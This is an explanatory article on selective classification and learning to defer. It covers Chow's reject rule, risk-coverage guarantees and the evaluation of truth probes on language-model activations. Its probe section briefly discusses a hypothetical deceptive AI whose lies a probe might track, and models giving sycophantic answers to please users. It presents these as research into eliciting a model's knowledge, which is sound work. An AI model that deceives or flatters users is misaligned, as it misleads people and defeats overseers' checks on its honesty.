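# Selective classification and learning to defer as models for handing questions to humans

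## The choice between answering and handing a question to a person

Selective classification and learning to defer are branches of statistics and machine learning that study when an automatic system should answer a question itself and when it should leave the question to someone else. In selective classification, the system may decline a question for a fixed penalty. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces this line of work to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018 as a choice, for each case, between a model's prediction and a human expert's decision. Deferral thus divides the cases between the model and the expert, while other designs leave every decision to the person and use the machine as an adviser.

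A news archive might receive a thousand factual claims a day and have to mark each one true or false. It uses a classifier, a program that assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels, and its fact-checkers have time to check about a hundred of the claims. Deferring a claim means passing it to a fact-checker, who then decides the label. The theory calls this person the expert but does not assume that they are accurate. A checker who makes the same mistakes as the program takes up time without removing any errors, so much depends on which hundred claims go to the checkers.

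With a perfect checker, the archive's choice would be easy if it knew the posterior probability for every claim, which is the probability that the program's label is correct given everything the program can see about the claim. The archive would defer the hundred claims where this probability was lowest. A real system can't provide this probability, but it can provide a confidence score, one number per question that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. This score can be high on a wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) failed to separate right answers from wrong ones when trained to predict the model's uncertainty, but succeeded when trained on labels of right and wrong. The link between uncertainty and error was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,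 which language models often repeat confidently.

### Reading an answer from a model's activations

Confidence scores usually come from a classifier's output, but they can also come from inside a model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and as it processes a sentence each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations for every word or piece of a word. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a linear probe, the common kind, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie towards one end of it and false statements towards the other, researchers call it a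 truth direction.

Ordinary probes learn from examples that people have labelled true or false, which is a problem where people cannot supply the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, were concerned that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up human errors, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, finds a direction in a model's activations without using labels. It turns each yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. It records the activations on both, then subtracts the average separately for the yes statements and the no statements, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer separate the two groups. Then it searches for a direction along which the two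 statements in a pair receive probabilities that add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that gave 0.5 to every statement would meet this condition, so the training objective also penalises probabilities near 0.5.

On ten datasets, averaged over five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the model directly and balanced its yes and no answers. A probe with access to correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tested misleading prompts, which placed a run of wrongly answered questions before the real one. These had little effect on most of the models, but one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% without the misleading prompt and 83.8% with it.

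One detail of the evaluation matters for what follows. The search does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever reading scored better on the test questions, which means that the correct answers supplied one bit of information, a single choice between two options. (They also describe a way to settle it without labels.)

### Burns's proposal: a short list of candidates

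A direction can pass the consistency test without representing the truth, because "what most people would say is true" also gives a claim and its negation opposite labels. A candidate truth feature is a pattern in the activations that behaves like a true/false label, whether or not it represents the truth. Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, expected strong future models to contain several candidate truth features and set out four hypotheses about how to deal with that.

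Burns supposed that a strong model would consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. A text predictor benefits from tracking whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true, but rarely from tracking whether one particular celebrity would, unless the prompt asks. He also supposed that researchers could list these features with something like contrast-consistent search, by finding one, then looking for another that passes the test and does not correlate with the first, and so on. His third hypothesis was that one feature on the list would be whether the statement is actually true. Choosing it would then take only a few bits of information, since three bits are enough to choose among eight candidates. Burns guessed that between one and three bits would remain, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not change the picture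 much.

The fourth hypothesis was that the last few bits need not come from human labels. If only two candidates are left, one for human opinion and one for the model's own view, then on questions too hard for any person the human-opinion feature should stay near 50%, while the model's-view feature should give a firm answer. A candidate that represents what a deceptive AI would say is harder to rule out. Burns suggested that such a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so its internal state should predict the points of disagreement better than the honest candidate's does.

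All this is conjecture about models stronger than people, and Burns presented it that way. He estimated a roughly 75 to 80% chance that such a model would represent truth in a usable form, with some adjustment to its prompts or training if necessary.

### Why the short list is in dispute

Fabien Roger made the first challenge to the count in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He reran the method repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. On one model, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Mixtures of these directions often worked as well, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's "beliefs" would take at least 20 bits. He also found that random directions, without training, reached about 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation flips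 the answers of any probe that scores below 50%.

Burns replied that many directions need not mean many features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can divide them, and all of those planes classify the statements in nearly the same way. Roger had also found that every probe dropped to chance when he removed the direction joining the average true statement to the average false one, which Burns took as support for a single feature. But this is weak evidence, because a commenter got the same drop using artificial data with two separate informative dimensions.

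For deferral, we need to know how often the candidates answer differently, and we can learn little about this from their accuracy. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time might disagree on as few as 1% of questions or as many as 17%. At the news archive, that is between 10 and 170 claims a day, and the checkers can handle 100.

The second challenge was to the test itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. The property can be irrelevant, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The "yes" statement gets probability one when the property holds and zero when it does not, and the "no" statement gets the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one, and neither ever falls between zero and one. The proof does not show that a linear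 probe can express every such property, or that training would settle on one, so the researchers also tested what happens in practice.

One experiment added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many had learned to tell the two words apart. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler version described only Alice's general outlook, which affected how she would classify companies, and never gave her answer on any item. Nearly half the probes then matched her classifications of companies but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. This last case most resembles the archive's problem, because such a probe would look accurate on most of the claims anyone thought to check.

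Contrast-consistent search tends to find whatever stands out most in the data, as do other label-free methods. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a much stronger successor that matched training on correct labels when the task was to check mathematical solutions or spot common misconceptions. It did no better than guessing when they invented a standard by which the better poem is the one that mentions the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Nearly every method tracked leaning more closely, even when the goal was to identify accuracy. They also tried something close to Burns's idea, combining many directions in the hope that one would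 be right, but this helped only partly.

Still, some cases look much as Burns described. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced the search with a calculation that scores and ranks directions by how consistently they separate the pairs. On some datasets, one direction scored well above the rest. On a set of questions about cause and effect, two did. The top one tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second probably represented truth, since it predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best run of contrast-consistent search. On other datasets, the scores were closer together, with no obvious cutoff.

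Truth probes detect more than the wording of a statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that use only the wording. After training on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, the probes scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49, or chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that the larger the share of facts a small model cannot produce, the less a single direction captures of what a full probe can read.

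It is still unclear how reliable a truth direction is outside the data used to find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, worked well on the others but were close to useless on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, and the researchers concluded that the same model has both general and narrow truth directions. Poulis and colleagues found that, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities mislabelled almost all the negated versions. Its accuracy recovered in the middle layers.

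*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how a reversal like this can go unnoticed. Its experiments use a game in which the prescribed answer is the true one in rounds with allies and the false one in rounds with rivals. In the ally rounds, the labels "true" and "prescribed" are identical, so a probe fitted only to those rounds could learn either, and more ally data wouldn't show which. The two possible probes would make opposite predictions in the rival rounds.

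Most of these experiments use open or older models and questions that people can grade, so they do not refute a conjecture about much stronger systems. They do weaken the idea that only one clear candidate will pass a consistency test. A probe may also find something other than truth in the sense the archive needs. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of the training data, and on some questions the majority will be wrong.

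### When the surviving candidates disagree

Suppose the archive has several probes that passed every check it could run, and on a particular claim one gives "true" a probability of 0.97 while another gives it 0.03. The archive can publish one probe's label or defer the claim to a person. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, the same result as if the probes had each given 0.5. But when the probes disagree, someone who could tell which one tracks the truth would have an answer at once.

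Most theories of deferral assume a single classifier with a single confidence score. Whether the archive can use them to decide its case depends on whether disagreement among the candidates can replace that score, and therefore on how much weight each candidate deserves. It also depends on the fact-checker, who may share the view of a candidate that tracks human opinion.

The theory comes first, from Chow's rule for known probabilities to rules that learn when to defer to a particular expert, and then to candidates that disagree. It is followed by benchmark experiments, experiments in which people answer the deferred questions, and clinical studies in which a doctor reads the deferred scan or test result.

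## Chow's rule for rejecting a case when the probabilities are known

While designing character readers, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline a question. His 1957 paper, from research at the Burroughs Corporation, dealt with numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine had to name the character or reject it. Poor printing and electrical noise made some signals fit two characters almost equally well. In a second paper, published in 1970 when he was at IBM, Chow mentioned what might follow a rejection, such as a second scan or inspection by a person. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

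Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how printing faults and noise distort it. The machine can then calculate the posterior probability of every label for any signal it receives. Designers almost never know this much, but the assumption separates the decision to defer from the problem of estimating probabilities.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and every deferral has a loss of c. A label with posterior probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p, which is lowest for the most probable label. The machine should therefore answer with that label if its probability of being wrong is at most c, and otherwise defer. (If that probability equals c, either choice is optimal.) The decision on one question does not change the loss on any other, so this rule also minimizes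 the total expected loss.

Suppose that c, the loss from a check, is 0.1 at the news archive. If the program's label has a 97% chance of being right, the expected loss from publishing it is 0.03, which is less than c. If the label has a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.3, so the claim should go to a fact-checker.

Chow calculated c by dividing the extra cost of a deferral over a right answer by the extra cost of a wrong answer over a right one. If a check costs $20, a published error costs $200 and a right answer costs nothing, c is 20/200, or 0.1. If the archive also earns $50 from each claim that the program labels correctly, and nothing from claims that go to a checker, c rises to 70/250, or 0.28, because deferring now also gives up the $50.

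The rule uses the same c for every claim, so c has to account for any mistakes the checker makes. Learning to defer replaces the fixed c with an expert whose accuracy varies from question to question.

If there are K possible labels and the penalty c for deferring is at least 1 − 1/K, deferring is never better than answering. The most likely label always has a probability of at least 1/K, so its chance of being wrong is at most 1 − 1/K. This limit is 0.5 for the archive's two labels and 0.9 for a machine that reads the ten digits.

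### How many errors each deferral removes

In the 1970 paper, Chow asked how the error rate changes as the machine defers more questions. Suppose the machine defers every question whose chance of error is above a threshold t, and the designer lowers t slightly. The newly deferred questions all had a chance of error of almost exactly t. If there are 100 of them and t is 0.3, deferring them removes about 30 errors. In general, a small decrease in the threshold removes about t errors for each additional question deferred.

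To see how the rule affects the archive's workload, suppose the probability x that a claim is true is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value is equally common. The most likely label is "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. With deferral cost c, the program answers when x is at most c or at least 1 − c, so coverage is 2c. The chance of error among the answered claims is spread evenly between 0 and c, so the selective risk is its average, c/2. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives c², the errors as a share of all claims. At c = 0.1, the program answers 20% of the claims, makes errors on 1% of all claims and has a selective risk of 5%.

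For the archive's thousand claims a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Deferral cost c | Claims the program answers | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 900 | about 203 | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The first hundred deferrals remove about 47 errors, or nearly one for every two claims checked. The rule defers 800 claims at c = 0.1, and deferring the last 200 as well would remove only 10 more errors, or one for every twenty checks. The archive has staff for a hundred checks a day, so in this example it is acting as if a check were 0.45 times as bad as an error.

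The table also shows how little a program can contribute when the loss per check, c, is small. At c = 0.1, the program's 10 errors add 10 to the total loss and the 800 deferrals add 80, for a total of 90. Deferring everything would give a loss of 100, and answering everything would give a loss of 250.

How much work goes to people depends heavily on how well the machine can tell the labels apart. Chow worked through a case with two equally common labels whose signals follow bell curves of the same width. At a threshold of 0.1, his formulas give 48% coverage and a selective risk of about 3.7% when the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, and 93% coverage and a selective risk of about 0.6% when they are four apart.

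Chow drew a practical conclusion from the relation between errors and rejects. Let R(s) be the share of questions that the machine rejects at threshold s. Lowering the threshold from t to 0 removes all the errors, and each small step removes s times the extra rejects, so the error rate at t is the sum of these steps:

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

In the uniform example R(s) is 1 − 2s, and the formula gives t², as before. The calculation needs only a count of rejects at each threshold. Chow recommended it because the machine can count its own rejects, but a person has to inspect its answers to find errors. He also suggested comparing the calculated errors with those found by inspection, to check the designer's assumptions about the probabilities.

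### When some mistakes cost more than others

Chow's 1957 paper allowed a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. For example, reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the average penalty for each possible answer and for rejecting the case, then chooses the option with the lowest average.

Suppose that publishing a false claim as true costs the archive 1, marking a true claim false costs only 0.2, and a check still costs 0.1. For a claim with probability x of being true, the label "true" costs 1 − x on average and the label "false" costs 0.2x. The archive should publish "true" when x is at least 0.9, publish "false" when x is at most 0.5, and defer in between. If both mistakes cost 1, it would defer everything between 0.1 and 0.9. A claim with x = 0.45 now gets the label "false" despite a 45% chance of error, because the label's average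 cost is 0.09, which is less than the cost of a check. With these costs, no claim is worth deferring once a check costs more than about 0.17, compared with 0.5 when both mistakes cost 1.

The same calculation can rule out deferral altogether. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes from a dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had the disease. He fixed the cost of a rejection at 12.5 and tried seven combinations of error costs and benefits for right answers. In four of them, rejection was never worthwhile because the error costs were fairly low compared with the benefits. In the most extreme of the other three, the cost was 400 for a missed case and 200 for a false alarm. The best policy in that case rejected 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without, and it improved the average result per patient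 from about −40 to −26.

Tortorella chose the two cutoffs from the rates of correct and false diagnoses he measured at different scores, rather than treating the network's score as a probability. In the extreme case, the cutoffs were 0.10 and 0.90. If the score had been an exact posterior probability, the same costs would have given cutoffs of about 0.09 and 0.75. Part of this gap may be chance, since he had only about 150 patients for choosing and testing the cutoffs.

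### Three ways to set the threshold

Many organisations can't say how bad a deferral is relative to an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared Chow's formulation, which needs that figure, with two that don't. An organisation can set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They proved that the same kind of rule is best in all three formulations: choose the label with the lowest expected loss, then answer if that loss is below a threshold and defer if it is above.

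Suppose the archive publishes a label with a 30% chance of error and sends a claim with a 10% chance of error to the checkers. Swapping them would lower the expected number of errors without changing the checkers' workload. The archive has done as well as it can only when no such swap is left, which means every published label is at least as likely to be correct as the model's label for any deferred claim.

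In the uniform example, a deferral cost of 0.1, a selective-risk limit of 5% and a coverage of 20% all lead to the same decisions. The 5% risk limit corresponds to a 10% threshold on the chance of error, because selective risk is an average over all the answered claims, and most of them are safer than the riskiest one. An archive that mistakenly deferred every claim with more than a 5% chance of error would halve its coverage to 10% and get a selective risk of 2.5%, half the limit it had set.

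A threshold cannot separate questions that have the same chance of error. Chow described an example in which three-eighths of the questions each have exactly a one-in-three chance of error and the rest have none. Any threshold then rejects all of the risky questions or none of them. To reject only some, the machine has to choose among them at random. Franc and colleagues included this in their general rule, which answers with a fixed probability when a case falls exactly on the threshold. If 375 of the archive's claims were equally risky and the checkers had time for 100, it would not matter which 100 they received.

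### Why a ranking is enough

In all three formulations, the threshold only divides the questions into a safer group and a riskier one. Franc and colleagues therefore asked how much information about the true risk a rejection score needs to contain. They call a score proper if, whenever one case has a lower true risk than another, it also has a lower score. The scores need not be probabilities. If three claims have error chances of 2%, 10% and 40%, scores of 1, 7 and 50 work as well as the percentages, as long as the archive adjusts its cutoff to match. The result also holds for a fixed classifier that is not optimal, so the archive can apply it to the program it already has.

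The archive could use a signal from inside a model, such as the gap between two probes' outputs on a claim (say 0.97 and 0.03), as a rejection score if larger gaps always go with a greater chance that the published label is wrong. The gap is not a probability, and the archive wouldn't have to convert it into one.

The three formulations differ in what else they require. When the limit is the checkers' time, the archive can sort the day's claims by score and defer the top hundred without knowing how risky any of them is. To meet a limit on selective risk, or to find the point where the chance of error passes c, it also needs some claims whose answers it already knows (trusted labels). How many it needs for a guarantee is a separate statistical problem.

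A disagreement signal is unlikely to rank claims perfectly by risk. A flag that records only whether two probes agree gives the same value to every claim on which they agree, even though some of those claims are far riskier than others. It ranks claims perfectly only if all the claims in each of the two groups carry equal risk. A finer signal, such as the size of the gap between the probes, still fails if both confidently repeat a common misconception, because the gap is then close to zero and the claim ranks among the safest.

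Franc and colleagues also proposed learning the ranking from examples. In one of their two methods, a designer records the classifier's errors on a set of labelled cases and trains a second function to predict them from the input. They proved that the ideal result of this training is the true risk. For the archive, this would mean using trusted labels to learn where the program fails.

### What goes wrong when the probabilities are estimates

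A new cutoff can compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities that don't change the order of the cases. For example, a program might report 99% whenever its real chance of being right is 90%, and 95% whenever it is 80%. Errors that change the order are harder to deal with. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the posterior probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each label.

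Suppose the archive's program reports too much confidence when it labels a claim true and too little when it labels a claim false. It labels 100 claims true with 95% confidence in each, but only 85 of the labels are right. It labels another 100 claims false with 85% confidence, and 95 of those are right. With c at 0.1, the archive following Chow's rule publishes the first group, which contains 15 errors, and defers the second for a loss of 10, so the total loss is 25. Moving the single cutoff so that the archive publishes both groups or defers both lowers the total to 20. With a strict cutoff for "true" and a lenient one for "false", the archive can publish the second group, with its 5 errors, and defer the first for a loss of 10, which lowers the total to 15.

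Fumera and colleagues report that they proved in other work the general advantage of using a separate threshold for each label, and that the method did better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images from several sensors. But separate thresholds correct only for errors that vary with the label. If the claims marked "true" mix ordinary facts with popular misconceptions, all with the same reported confidence, no cutoff for that label will separate them.

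Estimated probabilities tend to be too confident when a classifier has many inputs and few examples. In a 1972 paper, D. H. Foley drew the examples for two labels from the same distribution, so no classifier could do better than chance. Yet a linear classifier had an error rate of about 35% instead of 50% on the examples he fitted it to, even with three examples of each label for every input. With fewer examples, the rate was lower still. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B reads 4,096 activations, so the same ratio would require more than 12,000 examples of each label. Testing on fresh examples exposes the problem, but those examples need labels too.

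Chow's method of calculating errors from reject counts can't be relied on here either. Fukunaga and Kessell turned it into a formal test, also in 1972, which checked whether the classifier's average estimated chance of error over unlabelled cases matched the average their assumed model predicted. When they had to estimate the model from data, the error rates calculated from reject counts were lower than the real ones. Another weakness for the archive's purposes is that the test uses no labels, so it can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks popular opinion if both produce the same spread of scores.

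### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule rejects cases in which two or more labels are nearly equally likely. A machine may also receive a case unlike anything in its training data. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson separated the two situations, in work that Tortorella lists as extending Chow's rule to incomplete knowledge of the classes. Rejecting a case that falls between known labels is called ambiguity rejection, and rejecting one that lies far from all of them is called distance rejection. For distance rejection, they proposed a threshold on how common such an input is across all labels.

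Chow's rule can fail to reject unfamiliar cases because posterior probabilities compare the labels only with each other. Suppose the inputs for two labels follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and 2. An input of 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer centre, so neither label would plausibly produce it. But the second label is about 65 million times likelier to have produced it than the first, so that label's posterior probability is almost 1 and the rule answers. This would be correct if the curves were accurate, but such inputs would then hardly ever occur. In practice, an input of 10 is a sign that the curves are wrong, at least that far out.

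Truth probes have the same problem. When Poulis and colleagues tried their probe for statements about cities on negated versions, those versions were outside its training data, so a high reported probability would not have been a reason to publish.

Distance rejection has its own drawback, because how unusual a case is does not show how likely the program is to mislabel it. A claim may be easy to label even though its style is unfamiliar, and the program may mislabel a familiar-looking claim that repeats an old misconception. If the archive sends every unusual claim to the checkers, some of its hundred checks a day will go to claims that the program already labelled correctly.

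## Selective prediction and the trade between coverage and risk

Researchers who study selective prediction rank an existing model's answers by some score and measure its error rate on the questions it keeps. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, preferred setting a limit on this error rate to using Chow's penalty for deferring. Their example is an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is compared with a mistake.

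A selective classifier has two parts. The predictor f gives a label f(x) to every question x. The selection function g(x) is 1 if the machine answers the question itself and 0 if it defers. If y is the correct label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

where E stands for the average over all the questions the machine may receive. On a labelled sample, coverage is the number of answered questions divided by the total, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number answered. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, so moving the threshold changes both figures.

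### Drawing the curve by hand

Suppose the news archive's staff already know whether each of ten claims is true. They sort the claims by the program's confidence, highest first, and check how well the program would do if it answered only the first claim, then the first two, and so on.

| Claims answered | Score of the last one | Program's label | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
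| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.69 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.61 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Deferring more questions does not always make the remaining answers safer. If the archive raises its threshold so that it keeps three answers instead of six, its selective risk doubles, because it drops three correct answers and keeps the confident error in third place. A score that ranked all three errors last would give a selective risk of zero up to 70% coverage, then 12.5% at 80%, 22.2% at 90% and 30% at full coverage.

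### Turning a labelled sample into a guarantee

The archive wants to know the error rate on claims it has not yet seen, but a good result on a small sample may be luck. A program with a true error rate of 10% would get 20 claims in a row right about 12% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv built an algorithm that allows for this luck. The user supplies the program, a score, a labelled sample, a limit on selective risk, and a small probability δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee turns out false. For one fixed threshold, the algorithm treats each answered claim as a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with an unknown probability b. If the program answered n of the labelled claims and got k of them wrong, the algorithm finds the b that solves

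Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the binomial probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of so few errors would be below δ, so b serves as an upper bound. When k is zero, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. With δ at 5%, the archive needs 59 answered claims without an error for a bound below 5%, and 299 for a bound below 1%.

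The archive also has to find the threshold, and each one it tries could look better than it is by chance. The archive will tend to keep one that looks good, so luck becomes a bigger problem. The algorithm reduces this problem by searching with repeated halving, which takes only about log₂ m trials for m labelled claims, and by giving each trial an equal share of δ instead of the whole amount.

Suppose the archive has 1,000 labelled claims, a risk limit of 5% and a δ of 5%. The search takes ten trials, so each gets a δ of 0.5%. In the first trial, the model answers the 500 claims it is most confident about. If 10 of those answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 4.2%. This is under the limit, so the algorithm loosens the threshold and tries 750 claims. Now 30 answers are wrong and the bound is about 6.2%, so the algorithm tightens the threshold to 625 claims.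 With 17 errors, the observed rate is 2.7% and the bound is about 4.9%, which is acceptable. Seven more trials narrow the range between 625 and 750. If the archive had fixed the first threshold in advance, it would have had no search to correct for, and the bound at that threshold would have been about 3.4% instead of 4.2%.

The δ of 5% limits the chance of drawing a labelled sample for which the bound fails. If many archives followed the procedure, at most about one in twenty would have a real error rate above its bound.

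The bound is valid for any score, including the disagreement between two probes. A poor score reduces coverage or leaves the final bound far from the limit the user asked for. The halving search works best when risk falls steadily as the threshold tightens, but risk does not fall steadily in the ten-claim example.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. Their score was the largest output of the network's final layer, whose outputs are positive and add up to one. They used about 25,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 25,000 to test it. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. With δ at 0.1%, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while a network called ResNet-50 answered 59% of the test photographs. The measured error rate was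 1.9%. VGG-16, an older network, answered 54% under the same limit. When the first guess had to be right, ResNet-50 could answer only 26%.

Those coverage figures come from 2017 networks, but the algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two other ways to account for the search over thresholds. One corrects for every threshold on a list drawn up beforehand. The other chooses the threshold on one set of labelled examples and certifies it on another, which needs no correction. The paper's guarantee covers a complete, frozen system, so an archive that updated its program would have to certify the threshold again.

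*LEC* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, because its error limit holds on average over possible labelled samples as well as future questions. A threshold set from an unlucky sample can therefore lead to an error rate above the limit, and the method doesn't cap how often this happens.

### Summarising the curve in one number

Researchers who compare many scores usually want a single number for each curve, most commonly the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all coverage levels. For the ten claims, this area is 0.212, and it would be 0.065 if the three errors were ranked last. The difference, 0.147, is the excess area, which researchers introduced to measure the ranking separately from the program's accuracy.

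Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives a few confident errors far too much weight. The error in third place is among the answered questions at eight of the ten coverage levels, including the one where only three questions are answered. It contributes 0.143 to the total of 0.212, while the errors in seventh and ninth place contribute 0.048 and 0.021.

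Their replacement uses the generalized risk, which divides the number of errors on answered questions by the total number of questions, including deferred ones. For Chow's rule in the uniform example, this was c². Each error then adds the same amount at every coverage level where the machine answers that question. In the ten-claim example, the three errors contribute 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, a total of 0.14.

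The two areas can rank two scores differently. Suppose a second score ranks the same ten claims with the errors in fifth, sixth and seventh place. Of the 21 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, the first score ranks the wrong answer higher in 8 and the second does so in 9, so the second orders the claims slightly worse. The second score has the better area under the ordinary curve, at 0.197 against 0.212, but the worse area under the generalized curve, at 0.15 against 0.14.

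For a large number of questions, Traub and colleagues express the new area in terms of two familiar quantities. If a is the program's accuracy and A is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, the area is

(1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

which is half the chance that, of two questions drawn at random, the program is wrong on the one with the higher score. A program with 90% accuracy gets 0.05 if its scores are random, 0.023 if A is 0.8 and 0.005 if the ranking is perfect. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always improves the figure. The ordinary area and the excess area lack this property, and the excess area also still depends on the program's accuracy, which it was supposed to remove.

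Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, and switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had better accuracy and a better ranking than another but scored worse on the ordinary area. The cause was a handful of confident errors out of 446, on photographs that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

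Neither area is enough to choose between the scores for an organisation that already knows its workload. If the archive answers four claims in ten, using the first score results in one error and using the second results in none, but at seven in ten the first results in two errors and the second in three. The archive should compare scores at the coverage its checkers can support. Traub and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold.

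### What separates a real classifier from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, asked where the shortfall comes from. Their benchmark is a ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one. With that ranking, a program with accuracy a would make no errors until coverage exceeded a, and beyond that its accuracy on answered questions would be a divided by the coverage. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the program's real accuracy. At 70% coverage the ten-claim program gets 71.4% of its answers right instead of 100%, a gap of 28.6 points. Averaging the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess area.

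They proved that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- noise, the average chance that even the best possible label is wrong, given what the program can see;
- the limits of the model, or how far the program's labels fall short of the best possible ones;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by answering the wrong set of questions;
- sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test questions;
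- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes in the questions.

The sum is an upper limit, so it doesn't divide a measured gap into exact shares. For example, a larger network often reduces both the second and third terms.

In Chow's uniform example, the gap from the ideal comes from noise alone. The program has the exact posterior probabilities, so no score could rank the claims better. At 60% coverage it still gets 15% of its answers wrong, where the ideal would get none. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap is 0.09.

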